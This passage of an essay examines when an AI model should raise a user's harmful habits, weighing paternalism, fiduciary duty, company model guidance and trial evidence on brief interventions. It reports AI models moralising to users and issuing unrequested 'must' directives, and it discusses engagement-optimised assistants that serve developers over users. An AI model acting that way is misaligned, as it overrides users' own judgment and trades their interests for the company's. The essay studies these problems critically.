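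This handles the contrasting users fairly well. The solitary user and the parent are free to change, and the drinker's request for help last spring counts as evidence of what they value, though not as proof of what they value now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that companies already train models partly in this way, because raters usually judge whether replies are helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want those replies.

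The main difficulty is deciding which role the assistant has. Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, also tie the norms for an AI system to the role it fills, much as a boss may give an employee orders but not the reverse. The same household agent can serve as both a shop and a confidant, and Manzini and colleagues expect general assistants to blur such roles routinely. An assistant following a shop's norms would ignore the wine, while one following a friend's norms would not. Even when the role is settled, the ideal includes "do not manipulate", and applying that rule requires telling acceptable influence from manipulation, as with Bob and Diana. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms for society to negotiate.

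One practical advantage of roles is that users can partly set them. The drinker who asked for help cutting down gave the agent a task that a wine shop doesn't have. The drinker can withdraw that task by clearly saying they have changed their mind, but ordering another bottle would not be enough.

### Judgments that hold under every standard

The standards agree most about the nightly worry in the invented case. The user doesn't want it now, is unlikely to have it as a goal or to endorse it on reflection, and would be healthier without it. It is therefore a setback, though the assistant may not have contributed to it. Giving up cooking does not leave the parent worse off by any of the standards.

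The standards disagree about the wine. The outside view gives a reason for concern about the amount, but the other standards depend on facts that only the user can supply. The user who once asked for help now says "it's fine", which settles the matter only if present wishes are all that count. Under the other standards, it matters whether the user reconsidered or gave up.

Because nobody can be sure which standard is right, it also matters how easily the user could reverse the pattern. The user can stop ordering wine in a day but may not be able to get lost friends back, so in this respect the cancelled dinners are more worrying than the wine, even if the user is equally content with both.

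## Whether the assistant should say anything

The user is usually the best judge of whether a pattern is harming them, but they can't judge a pattern they haven't noticed. The argument for speaking starts from there and has four premises:

- The assistant may see a pattern that the user cannot.
- The user would probably want to know about it.
- Telling the user leaves them free to carry on.
- Staying silent while continuing to help is also a choice.

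If all four hold, an assistant that notices a pattern has a reason to mention it but not to refuse the next request, because the argument depends on leaving the choice with the user.

### Seeing what the user cannot

The user in the invented case placed every wine order but probably never counted them. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that people who see their chats one exchange at a time are unlikely to notice a drift over months, while the developer can see it in the accumulated data.

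A small study, *Behavior Latticing* (2026), suggests that software can also connect things people already know about themselves. It recorded what participants did on their screens for a few days and used a language model to infer their motives. One participant knew that they checked Instagram likes, competitive programming rankings and other people's salaries, but had never linked the three. The software inferred that they often judged themselves against other people. Participants agreed that about 76% of such statements revealed something important about who they were.

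One objection is that these inferences are often wrong, and a wrong one can hurt. In the same study, a man read the software's statement that the time he spent cooking with friends was harming his research. He agreed that the two competed for time but not that this was bad, yet the statement still made him wonder, "do I have a problem?" Another participant didn't recognise herself in several statements because the software had observed her only during spring break.

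The assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by reporting only what it has recorded, such as a weekly count of bottles. This works less well for a companion agent, because a remark like "You've seemed lonelier lately" is entirely interpretation, and the user has no record to check it against.

A user may also object that the assistant had no right to monitor them. Someone who learns that an agent has been counting their bottles may feel watched even if the count is right. *Behavior Latticing* warns that people may feel this more strongly when the software's conclusions sound critical. Lange accepts that a duty to detect what users can't see also gives the developer power over them, because the developer has to observe them more closely.

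There is a good reply in the case of the wine. The agent has the orders because it placed them, and it would still have them if it stayed quiet. Speaking at least shows the user what it has access to. But a developer that started analysing nightly chats for signs of low mood just to warn people would itself be creating the intrusion. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, proposes collecting such information only from users who opt in, and as little as possible. It adds that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits those effects.

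### Whether the user would want to know

Several people in the screen-recording study asked for copies of what the software had inferred about them. One thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the conclusion the software did. But these people had agreed to let researchers record their screens, and many of the inferences were about their work habits. Someone might welcome a remark about putting off difficult tasks but resent one about drinking.

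People sometimes prefer not to know. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the test that would tell them whether they carry the gene. But no treatment can prevent that disease, whereas someone who learns that their wine orders have quadrupled can order less. People are more likely to want to hear about a pattern the more they can do about it.

Surveys offer little direct guidance. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) asked people, among other things, whether a chatbot should behave in particular ways during emotional support. The answers ranged from "definitely should not" to "definitely should", with "it depends on the situation" in the middle. The researchers put this question only to people who had experienced the behaviour, so the answers omit everyone else's views. The survey also concerned distress and suicidal thoughts, a very different situation from a household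 agent noticing a change in the shopping.

The most natural objection to the assistant saying anything is that the user only asked for wine to be delivered, and unrequested comments on someone's private life are usually rude. One reply is that people can't ask about something they haven't noticed. But that reply would also justify comments on a user's weight, marriage or religion, so it needs a limit.

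The user's own goals could provide a limit. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends that when a request conflicts with preferences the user has stated before, the system should point out the conflict in its answer. *Position* similarly recommends that assistants explain any pushback by referring to the user's stated goals, and let the user override it. Under this limit, the assistant may say something to the drinker who asked last spring for help cutting down, because that was, in a way, a request for it to speak up. It would be intruding if it remarked that the parent had given up cooking, since the parent never made such a request.

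The invented user falls between these two cases. They say every night that they are worried, but they have never mentioned a goal about wine or seeing friends, so an assistant has more licence to bring up the worry than the wine.

A developer could ask all users at the start whether they want the assistant to tell them about changes in their habits. This would respect those who don't, but it would miss some who would benefit. Users who overestimate their self-control would see no need for the feature, and someone already hiding a problem would have a reason to decline it.

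### Paternalism and information

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions: an act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the act is done to benefit them. An agent that mentions the wine unasked meets the last two conditions, but it is much less clear that it meets the first, because the person still gets the wine.

John Stuart Mill, the best-known opponent of paternalism, would probably have allowed the remark. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a competent adult's own good never justifies forcing them to do anything, but is a good reason to try to persuade them. He imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if they only risk falling, Mill thought the bystander should warn them and let them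 decide whether to cross.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that aren't fully voluntary, for example because they don't know the facts, and it permits a short interruption to find out whether they know them. Hard paternalism overrides choices that are informed and voluntary. An agent that asks a user whether they know their weekly wine order has quadrupled is practicing soft paternalism at most, but withholding the wine after the user says yes would be hard paternalism.

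Present bias complicates this distinction. Ordering the late-night takeaway is an informed choice, but the same user would have decided against it that morning. Whether the choice is fully voluntary depends on which preference counts as the user's own.

Giving information is usually the mildest way to intervene because the user can ignore it, but it can still be manipulative. An assistant might truthfully say that the weekly wine order contains almost three times the recommended limit for one adult, which is misleading if two people share the wine. It might also wait to say this until the user is tired and upset. One test is whether the remark would have the same effect if the user knew why the assistant had picked that fact and that moment. A user who learned that the assistant had waited for a bad night would have good reason to discount what it said.

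Letting users opt in does not remove this problem. *Position* concedes that default settings, labels and interface wording can still steer people, and calls for independent checks on those too.

### Whose interests the advice serves

The company that makes an assistant may profit from how a user acts on its advice, as when a companion agent tells a lonely user to try the company's paid coaching plan. Lange argues that users can't reliably tell whether a response serves them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged.

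He compares the developer to a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who makes decisions for another person and must put that person's interests first. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest affected her judgment. By the same reasoning, a developer with a stake in engagement can wrong users even when the assistant's advice turns out well.

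Lange thinks the conflict of interest is harder to manage in AI than in financial advice. A regulator can examine or ban an adviser's commission because it is separate from the advice, whereas an assistant trained to increase engagement has the conflict built into how it responds. He recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the system treats users, and having outsiders review the training. If a developer can neither remove the conflict nor stop it from affecting users, he says the developer must end the conflicted activity.

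OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for keeping users on the site when that doesn't benefit them. Such a commitment helps only if someone outside the company can check it.

The conflict of interest is a reason to check what assistants say, but it doesn't justify silence, which can also benefit the company. A shop that sells wine through an agent earns more if the agent never mentions how much the user has ordered, and a companion agent gets more of the user's time in the evenings if it never asks about friends. When an agent does speak, the user can check a plain count of bottles more easily than a recommendation, and the developer can forbid the agent from promoting the company's own products in the same message.

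### When comments become moralising

An assistant that comments on a user's wine could go on to comment on their takeaways, bedtimes and spending. Each remark might leave the user free to decide, but together the remarks could make the assistant the judge of how the user lives. Repeated advice can therefore cause the kind of cumulative harm it was meant to prevent.

Sharma and colleagues describe this pattern in their analysis of Claude conversations. In some, ranging from about ten to more than 200 exchanges, the assistant judged users' spending, substance use, dating and gaming. It told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what they valued. Users kept asking whether their choices were acceptable, and often adopted the assistant's language and rules. The researchers rated this a moderate risk of disempowerment.

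These users had asked for verdicts, so the assistant had not forced its views on them. But the pattern shows that a person can lose some independence to an assistant that only gives advice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which also proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, says a fiduciary should act as an adviser, not a moral authority. An assistant could stay closer to the adviser's role by raising few patterns, asking what the user makes of them, and not repeating a remark the user has answered.

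### Whether silence is neutral

A household agent that chooses a user's wine, pays for it and arranges its delivery is more involved in the user's drinking than a neighbour who only sees the recycling bin fill up with bottles. If the pattern of drinking is harmful, the agent is contributing to it, so it can't defend its silence as staying out of the user's affairs.

Lange goes further and argues that a developer fails its users if it could detect a harmful pattern and doesn't try, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. His reason is that a fiduciary has a duty to find out, within reason, what competent judgment requires. He would have independent reviewers check any claim that monitoring is too expensive. This duty falls on the developer, which could meet part of it by changing the product for everyone. If an agent no longer reorders wine automatically for anyone, for instance,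 it may need to say less to individual users.

The main objection to speaking up is that people will stop confiding in an assistant that comments on what they tell it, so silence may do more good. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) cites reviews in which users of the mental-health chatbot Wysa valued its non-judgmental manner and felt relieved to disclose their feelings. One person quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sometimes preferred a chatbot to real people "because I don't feel judged or that they will ghost me".

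A user who felt judged might lose the only place where they talk about a problem. The assistant would also no longer see the pattern if an embarrassed user started buying wine without its help.

These reports show that people value not feeling judged, but an assistant can notice things without judging, just as a good nurse can ask about drinking without disapproval. The lack of judgment can also keep people away from others. Another user in *The Rise of AI Companions* called their chatbot an unhealthy way of coping with loneliness that gave instant gratification and kept them talking for hours. For that user, an assistant that never said anything would preserve the dependence as well as the freedom to confide.

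The seriousness of the objection depends on where the evidence came from. Commenting on shopping records risks less than commenting on something the user said at two in the morning. In the second case, the assistant could first ask whether the user wants to look back over recent weeks, and drop the subject if the user says no.

### Friend, doctor, bartender and butler

People in other roles also see patterns in someone's life, and custom or law guides when they speak.

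| Role | What they see | When they usually speak | What entitles them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | The person's mood and habits when they meet | Unasked, if they are worried enough | Affection and a shared history |
| Doctor | Symptoms, test results and what the patient reports | Routinely, as part of care | Training, and the patient's request for help |
| Bartender | One evening's drinking | When the customer is drunk | Responsibility for serving the next drink |
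| Butler | Almost everything in the household | Rarely and in private | The employer's trust |

The bartender's duty comes closest to checking requests one at a time. English law forbids knowingly selling alcohol to someone who is drunk, but it doesn't require a bartender to say anything to a regular who has had four glasses every night for a year and walks home steadily. An assistant that applied this standard would never mention the hypothetical user's wine.

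A household agent sees roughly what a butler sees. The butler's discretion protects the employer's privacy, but it also means that nobody in the house mentions the employer's drinking. A butler can resign, though, and may decide after twenty years that loyalty requires raising the problem privately. For an agent to raise a problem this way, its developer has to provide for it.

Friends can speak unasked partly because they risk something by doing so. A friend who brings up someone's drinking risks a quarrel, so the person knows that the friend means it. The person has probably also seen that friend make mistakes. An assistant risks nothing by speaking, and it can send the same remark to a million people, so a warning from it is weaker evidence that something is wrong.

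A doctor can ask every new patient how much they drink without accusing any of them, and an assistant can borrow this method. If it reviewed every standing order with every user twice a year, asking about the wine would imply no more suspicion than asking about the coffee.

None of these roles gives one party as much control over the relationship as a developer has. Lange points out that a doctor or teacher can't set and revise its terms alone, while a developer designs the relationship and can change it with an update. The butler's employer can also tell him to mind his own business and expect him to remember. Users need an equally dependable way to tell an agent the same thing.

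### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider users' deeper goals. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still try to do it their way. Applied to the wine example, this would mean mentioning the change and then placing the order.

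The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Reliance on Claude is less acceptable if the user has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the reliance isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources. This guidance fits the nightly reassurance better than the wine, which isn't a form of reliance on Claude.

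Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they add something to their lives and not out of compulsion. A single passage describes enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The constitution doesn't specify which is worse when an assistant has to risk one or the other, and it calls the related question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

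Anthropic mostly prefers judgment to fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can change how it behaves more broadly. It worries that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, could learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs. A model taught to comment whenever alcohol orders rise could learn the same thing.

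OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as fundamentally a tool to empower users and developers, and made as many of its instructions as possible easy to override, to avoid paternalism. The October 2026 version keeps most rules as defaults but asks for more judgment from the model, which it now calls GPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of its five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

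Mowshowitz quotes the passage most relevant to speaking up. It says GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think, instead of only following instructions literally or aiming for immediate approval. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise such points when appropriate, but it shouldn't privately decide what someone "really" wants or treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

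Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. This is firmer than the text, which says that GPT "can" raise these points, not that it must. An assistant would probably comply with both companies' documents whether it mentioned the wine once or never.

The email example is also easier than the wine example. An angry email is a single act that the user may regret by morning, and the anger is visible in the draft. Four bottles of wine are no such clear sign of a problem, and the document's example gives no guidance on how strong the evidence of a pattern should be before GPT mentions it. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint about the new examples.

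He also objects that OpenAI removed guidance about kindness and loving humanity and classified the change as retiring style rules, because he thinks the guidance was about more than style. This may matter here, because a model that points out a pattern out of concern for the user may choose a different time and tone than one following a rule about overlooked consequences. But OpenAI has kept "care" as one of its five values, so the practical difference could be small.

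Both documents leave a company to decide what counts as flourishing and how far a model may go to protect it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination of them should have that authority. OpenAI still makes these decisions itself, though Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

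### A rule for deciding when to speak

A simple calculation can combine the chance of being wrong with the stakes. Let p be the probability that the pattern is harming the user, B the benefit of speaking if it is, and C the cost of speaking if it isn't. The assistant should speak if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier screening example, about one flag in five was right, so p is 0.2. Suppose B is 10. If C, the harm from a false alarm, is 1, the expected benefit of speaking is 2 and the expected harm is 0.8, so the assistant should speak. If C is 3, the expected harm rises to 2.4 and the assistant should stay silent. The expected benefit and harm are equal when C is 2.5, so the assistant should speak if a false alarm does less harm than that, even though about four in five of its flags are wrong.

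A neutral question can reduce that damage. "I'm worried about your drinking" might cause a user with a new partner 3 units of embarrassment and annoyance. "Your wine order has gone from one bottle a week to four. Shall I keep it at four?" might cause only 1, because the user can say yes.

The question may also do less good, since someone with a problem can say yes too. If it reduces B from 10 to 6, the assistant should still speak, because 1.2 still exceeds 0.8. If B falls below 4, the question is too easy to dismiss to be worth asking. Wording and timing affect both numbers.

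If the user answers that a partner has moved in, p might fall to 0.05. Asking again would then have an expected benefit of 0.5 and an expected downside of 0.95, even if the second question annoyed the user no more than the first. The rule therefore supports asking once and accepting a plausible explanation until something new happens.

The rule compares speaking now with never speaking, although the assistant could also wait. When the harm of a false alarm is 3, the rule favors speaking only if p is above 3/13, or about 23%. A few more weeks of orders might raise p from 20% to 25%, and speaking would then have an expected benefit of 2.5 and an expected harm of 2.25. Waiting makes less sense for the cancelled dinners, whose effects are harder to reverse.

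B also includes an unstated assumption about how likely the user is to stop. Suppose that stopping the pattern is worth 50 and that one in five users who hear about it will stop, which gives a B of 10. Among users who already know how much they are drinking, perhaps only one in fifty will stop. B is then 1, and the assistant should stay silent even if a false alarm does only 1 unit of harm. B could even be negative if a correct remark shames the user into hiding the problem.

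Whether the assistant should speak can depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 to the user, and a loss of 2 to the company because some annoyed customers leave. The assistant should speak if C includes only the user's loss, but a company that adds its own gets a C of 3 and concludes that silence is best. This is the conflict of interest that Lange describes, and anyone who saw only the final threshold couldn't detect it.

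The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. In the screening example, speaking to all 1,210 flagged users would bring 240 of them a benefit of 10 each and the other 970 a harm of 1 each. The total benefit of 2,400 exceeds the total harm of 970, but the people harmed get nothing in return. That seems acceptable when the harm is a moment's annoyance. It is harder to accept if a controlling partner learns about someone's drinking by overhearing the remark on a kitchen speaker, even if such cases are rare enough to leave the total positive.

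Nobody has measured B or C for any real assistant, and B depends on which standard of harm the developer uses. For example, telling the happy solitary user about their cancelled plans would have a high B if the developer judged harm by average health, but a B of about zero if it used the user's own standards.

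## How to raise a pattern so that it helps

A remark about a pattern only helps if the user acts on it. Doctors and counsellors have the same difficulty with people who drink or gamble heavily and haven't asked for advice. They have a method for starting that conversation, and large trials of short conversations of this kind have found real but usually small effects. An assistant that speaks up should also expect limited results.

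### Asking before and after

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling for people who are undecided about changing. The psychologist William Miller began developing it in the 1980s and later worked on it with Stephen Rollnick. If a counsellor argues for change, an undecided person tends to argue against it, and can talk themselves out of changing. The counsellor therefore asks questions that lead the person to say why they might want to change, which practitioners call "change talk".

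Counsellors who have information to give ask permission to share it, state it neutrally, and then ask what the person makes of it. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) describes how staff at Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, did this by phone. The caller explained that the company was contacting the customers who had lost the most money in the past year, including this one, and asked whether the customer had time to talk. The caller then asked the customer to estimate their result for the year, and whether they wanted to hear the actual figure. After that, the caller asked about the customer's gambling habits and presented options such as taking a break.

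When a caller asks a customer for an estimate before giving the figure, both can learn from the answer. A customer who guesses 10,000 kroner and then hears 60,000 can see the gap without the caller saying that 60,000 is a lot. If the guess is right, the caller learns that the customer already knew, so more figures are unlikely to help. A household agent could likewise ask a user how much wine they think they order before offering the count.

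Motivational interviewing isn't neutral, however. The Norwegian callers encouraged only change talk, because they wanted customers to gamble less. An assistant that did this about wine would steer the user towards an answer that may be wrong for them, and the user might not notice. Counsellors who use the method try to stay neutral about decisions with no clearly better option, such as whether to donate a kidney. An assistant can ask the method's questions too, but it has reason to stay neutral about the answers until the user says they want to change.

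### Reactance

Reactance is the urge to resist when a freedom seems threatened. It can make people want things they didn't want before. *Don't touch that dial*, a paper on smart thermostats, gives the example of someone looking forward to a quiet evening at home who starts wanting the family car when a sibling asks to borrow it. Similarly, a user who had half decided to skip this week's wine might order it because the agent told them to cut down.

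People often find "you must" and "you need" more threatening than "you could" and "consider", according to *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?* explains that people probably also feel more threatened the more a message seems intended to correct them. Polite wording may therefore fail if the user can tell that the assistant is waiting for a particular answer.

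*Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising* cites pooled evidence that people who feel a threat to their freedom are harder to persuade. But some experiments used language that few real campaigns would, such as "Stop the denial!" in an appeal for organ donors, so their results probably overstate how much wording matters in an ordinary remark. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* notes that younger people show more reactance than older ones, so a teenager may resent a sentence that a grandparent finds helpful.

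### Brief advice about drinking

The largest body of evidence on unrequested remarks comes from doctors and nurses who raise drinking with patients who came in about something else. Kaner, Beyer and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations*, reviewed 69 randomised trials for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence. Each intervention took less than an hour in total, over at most five sessions, and typically included feedback on the patient's drinking, information about harm and advice on cutting down.

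The main analysis covered 34 trials with 15,197 participants, who drank an average of 244 grams of alcohol a week before the trials. After a year, patients who had received a brief intervention were drinking 20 grams a week less than those who had received little or nothing. That is a reduction of about 8%, or a quarter of a bottle of wine a week. The true average difference is probably between 12 and 28 grams. If four bottles a week were harming the invented user, an average response would still leave them drinking about three and three-quarters.

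That average could mean that everyone drank 8% less, or that one person in twelve stopped and nobody else changed. Even in the second case, the earlier rule for deciding when to speak gives less reason to speak. Its example assumed that one in five users would stop, which made a correct remark worth 10. If one in twelve stops, a correct remark is worth about 4.2. With a 20% chance that the pattern is harmful, the expected benefit of speaking is 0.83. The expected harm is 0.8 if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, so speaking is barely worthwhile.

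Saying more doesn't seem to help. Kaner and colleagues found that longer counselling reduced drinking no more than a brief intervention, although only three trials made the comparison and the estimate was very imprecise. *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist* describes a trial in 29 British general practices. One group of patients got simple feedback and a leaflet, a second also got five minutes of structured advice, and a third got the advice followed by 20 minutes of motivational interviewing. Risky drinking fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The trial had no untreated group, so it's unclear how much of the fall the feedback caused.

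Motivational interviewing does poorly in one comparison. Beyer, Lynch and Kaner (2018), in *Brief Interventions in Primary Care*, report that plain advice cut drinking by 33 grams a week and counselling by only 0.2. They advise caution because the age of the trials may explain the gap. Newer trials tend to show smaller effects whatever the method, perhaps because they enrolled lighter drinkers. The case for asking permission therefore rests more on respect and on people's tendency to resist being told what to do than on proof that patients who get counselling drink less.

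Software seems to reduce drinking about as well as a clinician does. In 42 trials, digital programmes reduced drinking by 23 grams of alcohol a week, and the five small trials that compared the two directly found no evidence of a difference. Beyer and colleagues also report ingredients associated with larger effects. In conversations with clinicians, these included encouraging patients to record the times and situations in which they drank heavily. In digital programmes, they included suggesting something to do instead of drinking and presenting the message as coming from a credible source. The finding about credible sources is in tension with some early research on reactance, in which people resisted more when the source seemed more credible.

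In a later and larger trial, *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, Oldham, Beard and colleagues (2024) recruited 5,602 risky drinkers in the UK who wanted to cut down. They sent half to the Drink Less app and half to a National Health Service advice page. After six months, the app group had cut their drinking by 0.98 units a week more than the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. This analysis assumed that people who didn't answer the final survey were drinking as much as at the start. When the team estimated the missing answers statistically instead, the difference was 2 units, and significant. Even among people who want to change, the benefit may be only about one small glass of wine a week.

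In many of these trials, the comparison groups also drank less by the end, possibly because answering questions about drinking makes people think about it. If so, a neutral question from an assistant could have some effect even without advice.

### A call or a letter about gambling

The company in the Norwegian gambling trial was in a position closer to a household agent's, because it had its customers' records and had sold them the product. Jonsson and colleagues drew 3,009 people from the 0.5% of customers who had lost the most in a year. They formed groups of three with the same sex and similar ages and losses, then randomly assigned one person in each group to get a phone call, one to get a letter and one to get no contact. The letter contained the same kind of personal figures and questions as the call.

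Over the next 12 months, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the house's margin) fell by 30% after a call, 13% after a letter and 7% with no contact. The calls lasted six minutes on average. The 7% fall matters because people whom a company picks at their worst often improve anyway. If a developer tested an assistant's remarks by flagging users at a peak and looking again a year later, it would see progress whatever the assistant had said.

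The 30% probably overstates the effect of deciding to call someone. Staff completed calls with only 633 of the 1,003 customers in the phone group, and the published graph covers only groups in which both the call and the letter reached their recipients. Customers who answer the phone and agree to talk may be more willing to change. If the customers staff didn't reach cut back by only 7%, the average reduction across the phone group would be about 21.5%, still well above the letter's effect. Customers could also have moved some of their gambling to other companies.

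The call worked better than the letter for customers who mostly played casino games or gambling machines, but no better for those who mostly bought lottery tickets, who may have had less to reconsider. At the end of the call, staff judged 58% of the casino players to be motivated to change, compared with 26% of the lottery players.

A push notification about wine is like the letter, while a remark the user can answer is more like the call. But the Norwegian callers were people, and customers may have taken a person's concern more seriously than they would a program's. Other companies' results don't settle this. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* says that few studies exist and that the Norwegian findings need replication. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* covers 2,576 Dutch customers, but the company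 chose whom to contact, and the researchers could find a comparable customer for only 62% of them and had to leave out the rest, who were the bigger gamblers.

### Comparing people with their peers

Many alcohol programmes tell people how their drinking compares with that of others of the same age and sex. Heavy drinkers often believe that most people drink as much as they do, and the comparison can correct that mistake. Beyer and colleagues cite an analysis which found that personalised feedback alone was among the approaches that most consistently helped heavy-drinking students. Mun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) pooled students' individual data in *Brief Alcohol Interventions are Effective through 6 Months* and found effects that lasted about six months. Neither result shows the effect of peer comparison alone, since these programmes usually include other feedback. Drink Less also includes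 a peer comparison, but it is one of eight modules, so the trial can't show what the comparison contributed.

Peer comparisons can backfire on people who are doing better than average. In 2007 the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues told households in a Californian town how their electricity use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more unless the message also included a smiley face to show approval. Similarly, if an assistant tells a household that orders one bottle of wine a week that similar homes order three, the household could take that as permission to order more.

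A comparison with other people also needs the right peers. The happy solitary user cancels more plans than most people and has no reason to want to socialize as often as they do. It is usually better for an assistant to compare users with their own baseline, because that doesn't imply that other people's lives are the standard.

### Prompts, delays and timers

Researchers can test short phone prompts with a micro-randomised trial. Several times a day, software decides at random whether to send each person a prompt, and researchers compare what that person does with and without one. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* did this at 187,517 moments with patients with high blood pressure. In the hour after an activity prompt, patients took about 1% more steps than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

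Prompts can also become less effective over time. In the 42-day HeartSteps trial, an app could send 37 adults up to five suggestions a day to move more, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses its data. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that a suggestion clearly increased walking over the next half hour in the early days, but that this effect shrank over the following weeks.

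Short delays do better. The phone app "one sec" makes users wait, by default for six seconds, before a chosen app opens, and then offers them the option of turning back. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment with 269 teenagers. After two weeks of ordinary use, the app treated them in one of three ways for four weeks:

| What the teenager had to do | How often | Change in daily social media use |
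|---|---|---|
| Wait six seconds | Every opening | 36% less |
| Say how long they planned to stay, with a reminder if they went over | Every opening | 31% less |
| Think about why they were opening the app and how they felt | Every fifth opening | Almost none |

The reductions held for the full four weeks, and the teenagers were as satisfied with social media as before. The poor result for reflection is hard to interpret because those prompts appeared only a fifth as often. Planning worked best for teenagers with low self-control, who cut their use by 36%, compared with 25% for those with high self-control. A reminder based on a plan also holds people to their own intention rather than someone else's idea of a sensible amount.

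Over longer periods, users may get used to the delay. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,039 existing users of "one sec" for an average of 13.4 weeks. They tried to open the chosen apps less and less often, but when they did try, they also became less likely to turn back. This could be a success, since several users said that by then they only opened an app for a reason. But another said that waiting had become just a step in opening Instagram and no longer stopped them as much. It isn't possible to tell from the logs which explanation is right, and the study had no comparison group.

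TikTok's time-limit prompts did much less. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, a company experiment found that the prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok said that the complaint quotes misleadingly and takes old documents out of context. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) describes another internal test of TikTok's screen-time tools, which found a drop of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Internal documents indicate that TikTok's leaders required the tools to reduce use by no more than 5%, or about 12 minutes for a teenager who spends four hours a day on the app. Results like these reflect the limits a company set, so they may greatly understate how much prompts can reduce use.

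Chatbots have begun to use timers too. In 2025 OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions, and some laws now require reminders of various kinds. No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders change how people use a chatbot.

The invented user would probably never see such a reminder. Fifteen two-minute requests for reassurance add up to half an hour a week, and ordering wine takes seconds, so no single chat is long enough to trigger a timer. A timer responds to the length of one session and treats everyone alike, so it can't produce a false accusation, but it also gives the user no more information than a clock would. A remark about a person's own pattern can give them new information, but it can also be wrong, so it needs to leave room for the user to say so.

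### Chatbots that comment on their own use

The closest recent experiment is *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested live warnings about risks in people's chatbot conversations. It compared participants' behaviour in weeks with and without visible warnings. The paper acknowledges that participants' tasks may have changed between weeks, or that they may have grown more careful because they knew what the researchers were studying. Participants rated how helpful the warnings were, but a mistaken warning can still seem helpful. The warnings also concerned events within a conversation, not a change over months.

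*Designing for the Moment* (2026) used a stronger design for a different question. A WhatsApp chatbot sent participants one suggestion a day for two weeks. Half got prompts to act immediately in the first week and prompts to reflect before acting in the second. The other half got the reverse order, so novelty couldn't favour either kind of prompt. This design doesn't suit a remark about a six-month pattern, because a user who has heard that their wine order quadrupled can't unlearn it. To test such remarks, a developer would have to randomly assign users to different wordings, or to silence, and follow them for months. Until someone does, the evidence for them comes from clinicians, gambling companies and phone apps.

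### Three ways to raise the nightly worry

The assistant has more licence to raise the nightly worry than the wine, but it could still do it badly by accusing the user:

> "You've become dependent on my reassurance, and it's making your anxiety worse. You need to stop asking."

The assistant has a record of the user's questions, but it doesn't know that the user is dependent or that its answers are making the anxiety worse. "You need to" invites resistance to being told what to do. The remark also shames someone who is already afraid of having annoyed people, and who may then worry that they have annoyed the assistant.

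A developer that wanted to avoid all of this might approve something safer:

> "Remember that everyone worries sometimes. Take care of yourself!"

This accuses nobody, but the user can't tell what prompted it, whether it is about tonight's email or the whole winter, or what they might do about it. In the melioration experiments described earlier, a general hint helped much less than an explanation of which choice caused the problem. Vague, kind messages are also easy to send often, and users will soon learn to skip them.

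A better remark gives the record, admits that it has more than one explanation, and asks:

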